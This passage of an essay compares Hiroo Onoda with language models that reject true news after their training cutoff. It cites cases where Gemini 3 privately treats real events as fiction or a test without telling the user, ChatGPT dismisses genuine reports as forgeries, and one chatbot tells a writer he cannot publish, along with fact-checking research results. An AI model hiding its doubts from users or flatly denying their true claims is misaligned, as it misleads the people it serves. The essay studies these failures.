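Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, soon encountered the same doubts when she asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* she quotes from the summary of the model's working notes, the text it produces before its answer. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model took that date to be in the future and decided that it must treat the newsletter "as a purely fictional scenario". It also assumed that GPT-5, a real model that the newsletter discussed, was invented. According to the review that quotes Karpathy, Gemini's editing suggestions contained no hint of this.

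Search did not always remove the doubt either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes asking Gemini 3 in February 2026, with search running, who led the US Department of War. It correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but wrote in its notes that news pages dated 2026, with a second Trump term and JD Vance as vice president, suggested "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled scenarios set in the future. It took the date in its system prompt as support for this.

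The author says that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer. It only had to report what was on the pages, whether or not it treated them as real. Onoda could not have handled the news this way, because believing it would have required him to come down from the hills. Gemini's mistake mostly wasted users' time, though an editor who takes a news report for fiction without saying so might well let a factual mistake pass.

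The notes are imperfect evidence of why the model answered as it did. Blair quotes a summary that Google provided, and a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

### "That didn't happen"

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time that day, the magazine *Wired* asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes *Wired* as saying it used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity.

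ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini answered correctly, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

ChatGPT had good reason to doubt the claim, since the question offered no evidence beyond its own wording, surprise raids to seize foreign presidents are rare, and people do put false premises to chatbots. But it had no good reason to deny the claim outright. The version *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its training data would have contained nothing about the raid whether or not it had happened.

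Two days later, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question and got the right answer, because this time it searched the web. Their CJR article, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), argues that outdated training data was not the real problem, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching takes time and money, so automatic systems decide which questions need it, sometimes wrongly. A Perplexity spokesman told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud and given it fewer resources. Marcus found that ChatGPT was answering correctly a few hours after *Wired*'s test, and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem.

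*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, describes a longer dispute with ChatGPT over the same event. Nobody seems to have verified the transcript, and the blogger doesn't say which version of ChatGPT it was. The blogger gave the chatbot a list of news outlets that had reported the capture, then the text of a BBC report, an Associated Press report and President Trump's address to Congress. ChatGPT rejected all of them as fabrications.

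The chatbot's objections contradicted one another. It counted missing spaces in the BBC byline as a sign of forgery, though text copied from a web page often loses its spaces. The Associated Press report was cleaner, and the chatbot answered that "the more 'authentic' it looks, the more revealing the seams become". It found contradictions in that report suspicious, but later objected that the whole collection fitted together too neatly. Onoda had been just as inconsistent about the Yamashita leaflet and the radio.

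The chatbot also argued that such a huge event would have left traces everywhere, and that it could see none. But if its training data ended before January 2026, as its answers suggest, it would have seen no traces whether or not the event had happened. Their absence should therefore not have affected its view, though it would have been good evidence for someone who had been following the news. The chatbot advised the blogger to look for independent confirmation, apparently without running a search itself.

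On 22 May the blogger asked the model whether it had changed its mind about Zohran Mamdani being mayor of New York, another fact it had denied. The model replied that its denial had been too categorical. In its next message it wrote that it had overcorrected and had no evidence for reversing its position. The blogger had offered no new evidence with the question, so we can learn little from these changes about what would persuade the model.

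### How often models reject true news

Stories like these spread because they are funny or infuriating, so they cannot show how common the problem is. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured its frequency in seven models, most of them small or fairly old by 2026.

For the news test, the researchers used Wikipedia's current events pages to collect claims about events in 2024 and 2025, all after the models' cutoffs. They kept 3,995 true claims that the models had judged false when given no evidence. They then supplied accurate evidence from the sources Wikipedia cited and asked again. A model that still called the claim false had rejected true news.

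A second test measured wrongful acceptance. It used older claims from fact-checking collections, and GPT-4o rewrote the accurate evidence to support the wrong verdict. The researchers counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time they asked without providing evidence. The last column of the table shows how often false evidence made a model abandon a confident and correct verdict.

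| Model | True news still rejected | Confident correct verdicts abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

Llama3-8B looks like the opposite of a holdout in the first column, but it also changed most of its correct verdicts when given false evidence. Every claim in the news test was true, so a model could score well by tending to agree with whatever it read. Phi-4 did badly on both tests, rejecting three-quarters of the true news and abandoning half of its confident correct verdicts, so a general tendency to reject or accept what it read doesn't explain its mistakes.

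The two columns come from different sets of claims, and the first covers only news that the models had initially got wrong. Mistral-7B was confident and correct on only about 5 per cent of the claims in the second test, so its 28 per cent is calculated from that small share. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a current chatbot with a search tool would reject the news. Size seems to help, since accurate evidence corrected the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 more often than false evidence misled it, while the reverse was true of the 8-billion-parameter version.

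Sun and colleagues also tried to help the models choose by asking each question several times with the evidence and several times without it. They used the model's own verdict only if it was clearly more consistent than its verdict with the evidence. Across six models, overall accuracy was between 57 and 63 per cent, on a task where guessing would get about half right. A model can consistently give the wrong answer, as Onoda did.

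Earlier studies showed that models differ in how easily a document can override what they learned in training. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2023) tested this with false passages written by a language model. *ClashEval* (Wu et al., 2024) found that a model's confidence can affect whether the document overrides what it learned. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

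A genuine but outdated document can also mislead a model. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports an experiment with yes-or-no questions whose answers had changed over time. Models that had learned the newer answer often reverted to the old one when the question came with an outdated passage. Because their training was more current than the passage, a general rule of always following the supplied text would have made their answers worse.

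*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a test that more closely resembles what a search tool returns. It mixes correct pages with real pages that are out of date and pages in which a model has swapped names or other details. In one version, the fabricated pages have suspicious addresses, such as one containing "totally-real-news". In the other, the addresses are hidden, so the model being tested has to compare the pages with one another.

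### Onoda and the models compared

Scholars do not appear to have compared Onoda with language models, so this comparison relies on individual cases. Onoda and Gemini 3 both began with a picture of the world that had once been accurate, and both protected it with auxiliary hypotheses. Onoda proposed a team of radio forgers, and the models proposed a faulty clock, AI-generated Wikipedia entries, satire and a test. Each explanation accounted for the evidence without requiring a change of date.

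They also had some reason to suspect a trick. Onoda had learned at Futamata how to deceive an enemy with false information. Blair speculates that Gemini 3 went through so many artificial tests in training that it came to treat every situation as one. Researchers such as Sun and colleagues do give models false documents, and users lie to chatbots. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found AI-made images circulating after Maduro's capture, including one of soldiers escorting him. A chatbot might have correctly rejected such an image as fake while wrongly denying that Maduro had been captured.

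Onoda and the models also trusted some sources much more than others. Onoda rejected leaflets for decades but accepted Taniguchi's order, and Gemini rejected everything Karpathy showed it but accepted the results of its own search. The resemblance is only partial, because Taniguchi also released Onoda from his duty, whereas Gemini did not need anyone's permission to say that the year was 2025.

Some newer models have written more sensibly about their outdated knowledge. In May 2026 the blogger sphelps, in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, asked several models what they could infer about the world since their cutoffs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both took the date from their system prompts. Claude said that the date might be part of a test, and that a current headline or a trustworthy timestamp could easily settle the matter. It named in advance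 the evidence that would change its view, which Onoda hardly ever did. But sphelps had asked for this kind of reasoning, and a model may not produce it when a user mentions the news in passing.

Onoda lived on Lubang for almost thirty years and knew roughly how long he had been there. A model doesn't experience the time that passes after its training cutoff, so it starts a conversation two years later in the same state as it would the next day. It can account for the gap only by estimating its length or by reading the date.

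A model also risks nothing by accepting that the world has changed, whereas Yokoi expected a court martial if he surrendered. A chatbot can often check a claim in seconds, which makes a flat denial harder to excuse. If it accepts false news, the user suffers the consequences, but a search usually reduces the risk of both accepting false news and rejecting true news.

Corrections a model accepts in one conversation normally don't carry over to the next unless the developer supplies some form of memory, whereas Onoda needed convincing only once. In That Howling Infinite reprints an essay by Abe Gurko, who argued with ChatGPT until it admitted that Mamdani was mayor. When Gurko then showed it the finished essay, it told him that Mamdani was not the mayor and that he could not publish the piece as written. One advantage of this forgetting is that distrust cannot build up across conversations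 the way Onoda's did over the years. Within a long conversation, though, a model's earlier denials are part of the text it continues from, which may be why the dispute about Maduro went on for so long.

The largest difference is that language models accept false evidence more readily than Onoda did. He rejected nearly every claim from the other side, so he almost never accepted a false one. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, every model gave up more than a quarter of its confident, correct verdicts when it read false evidence. Training a model to defer to whatever a user shows it would have prevented Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3, but it would also make the model easier to fool with a forged article.
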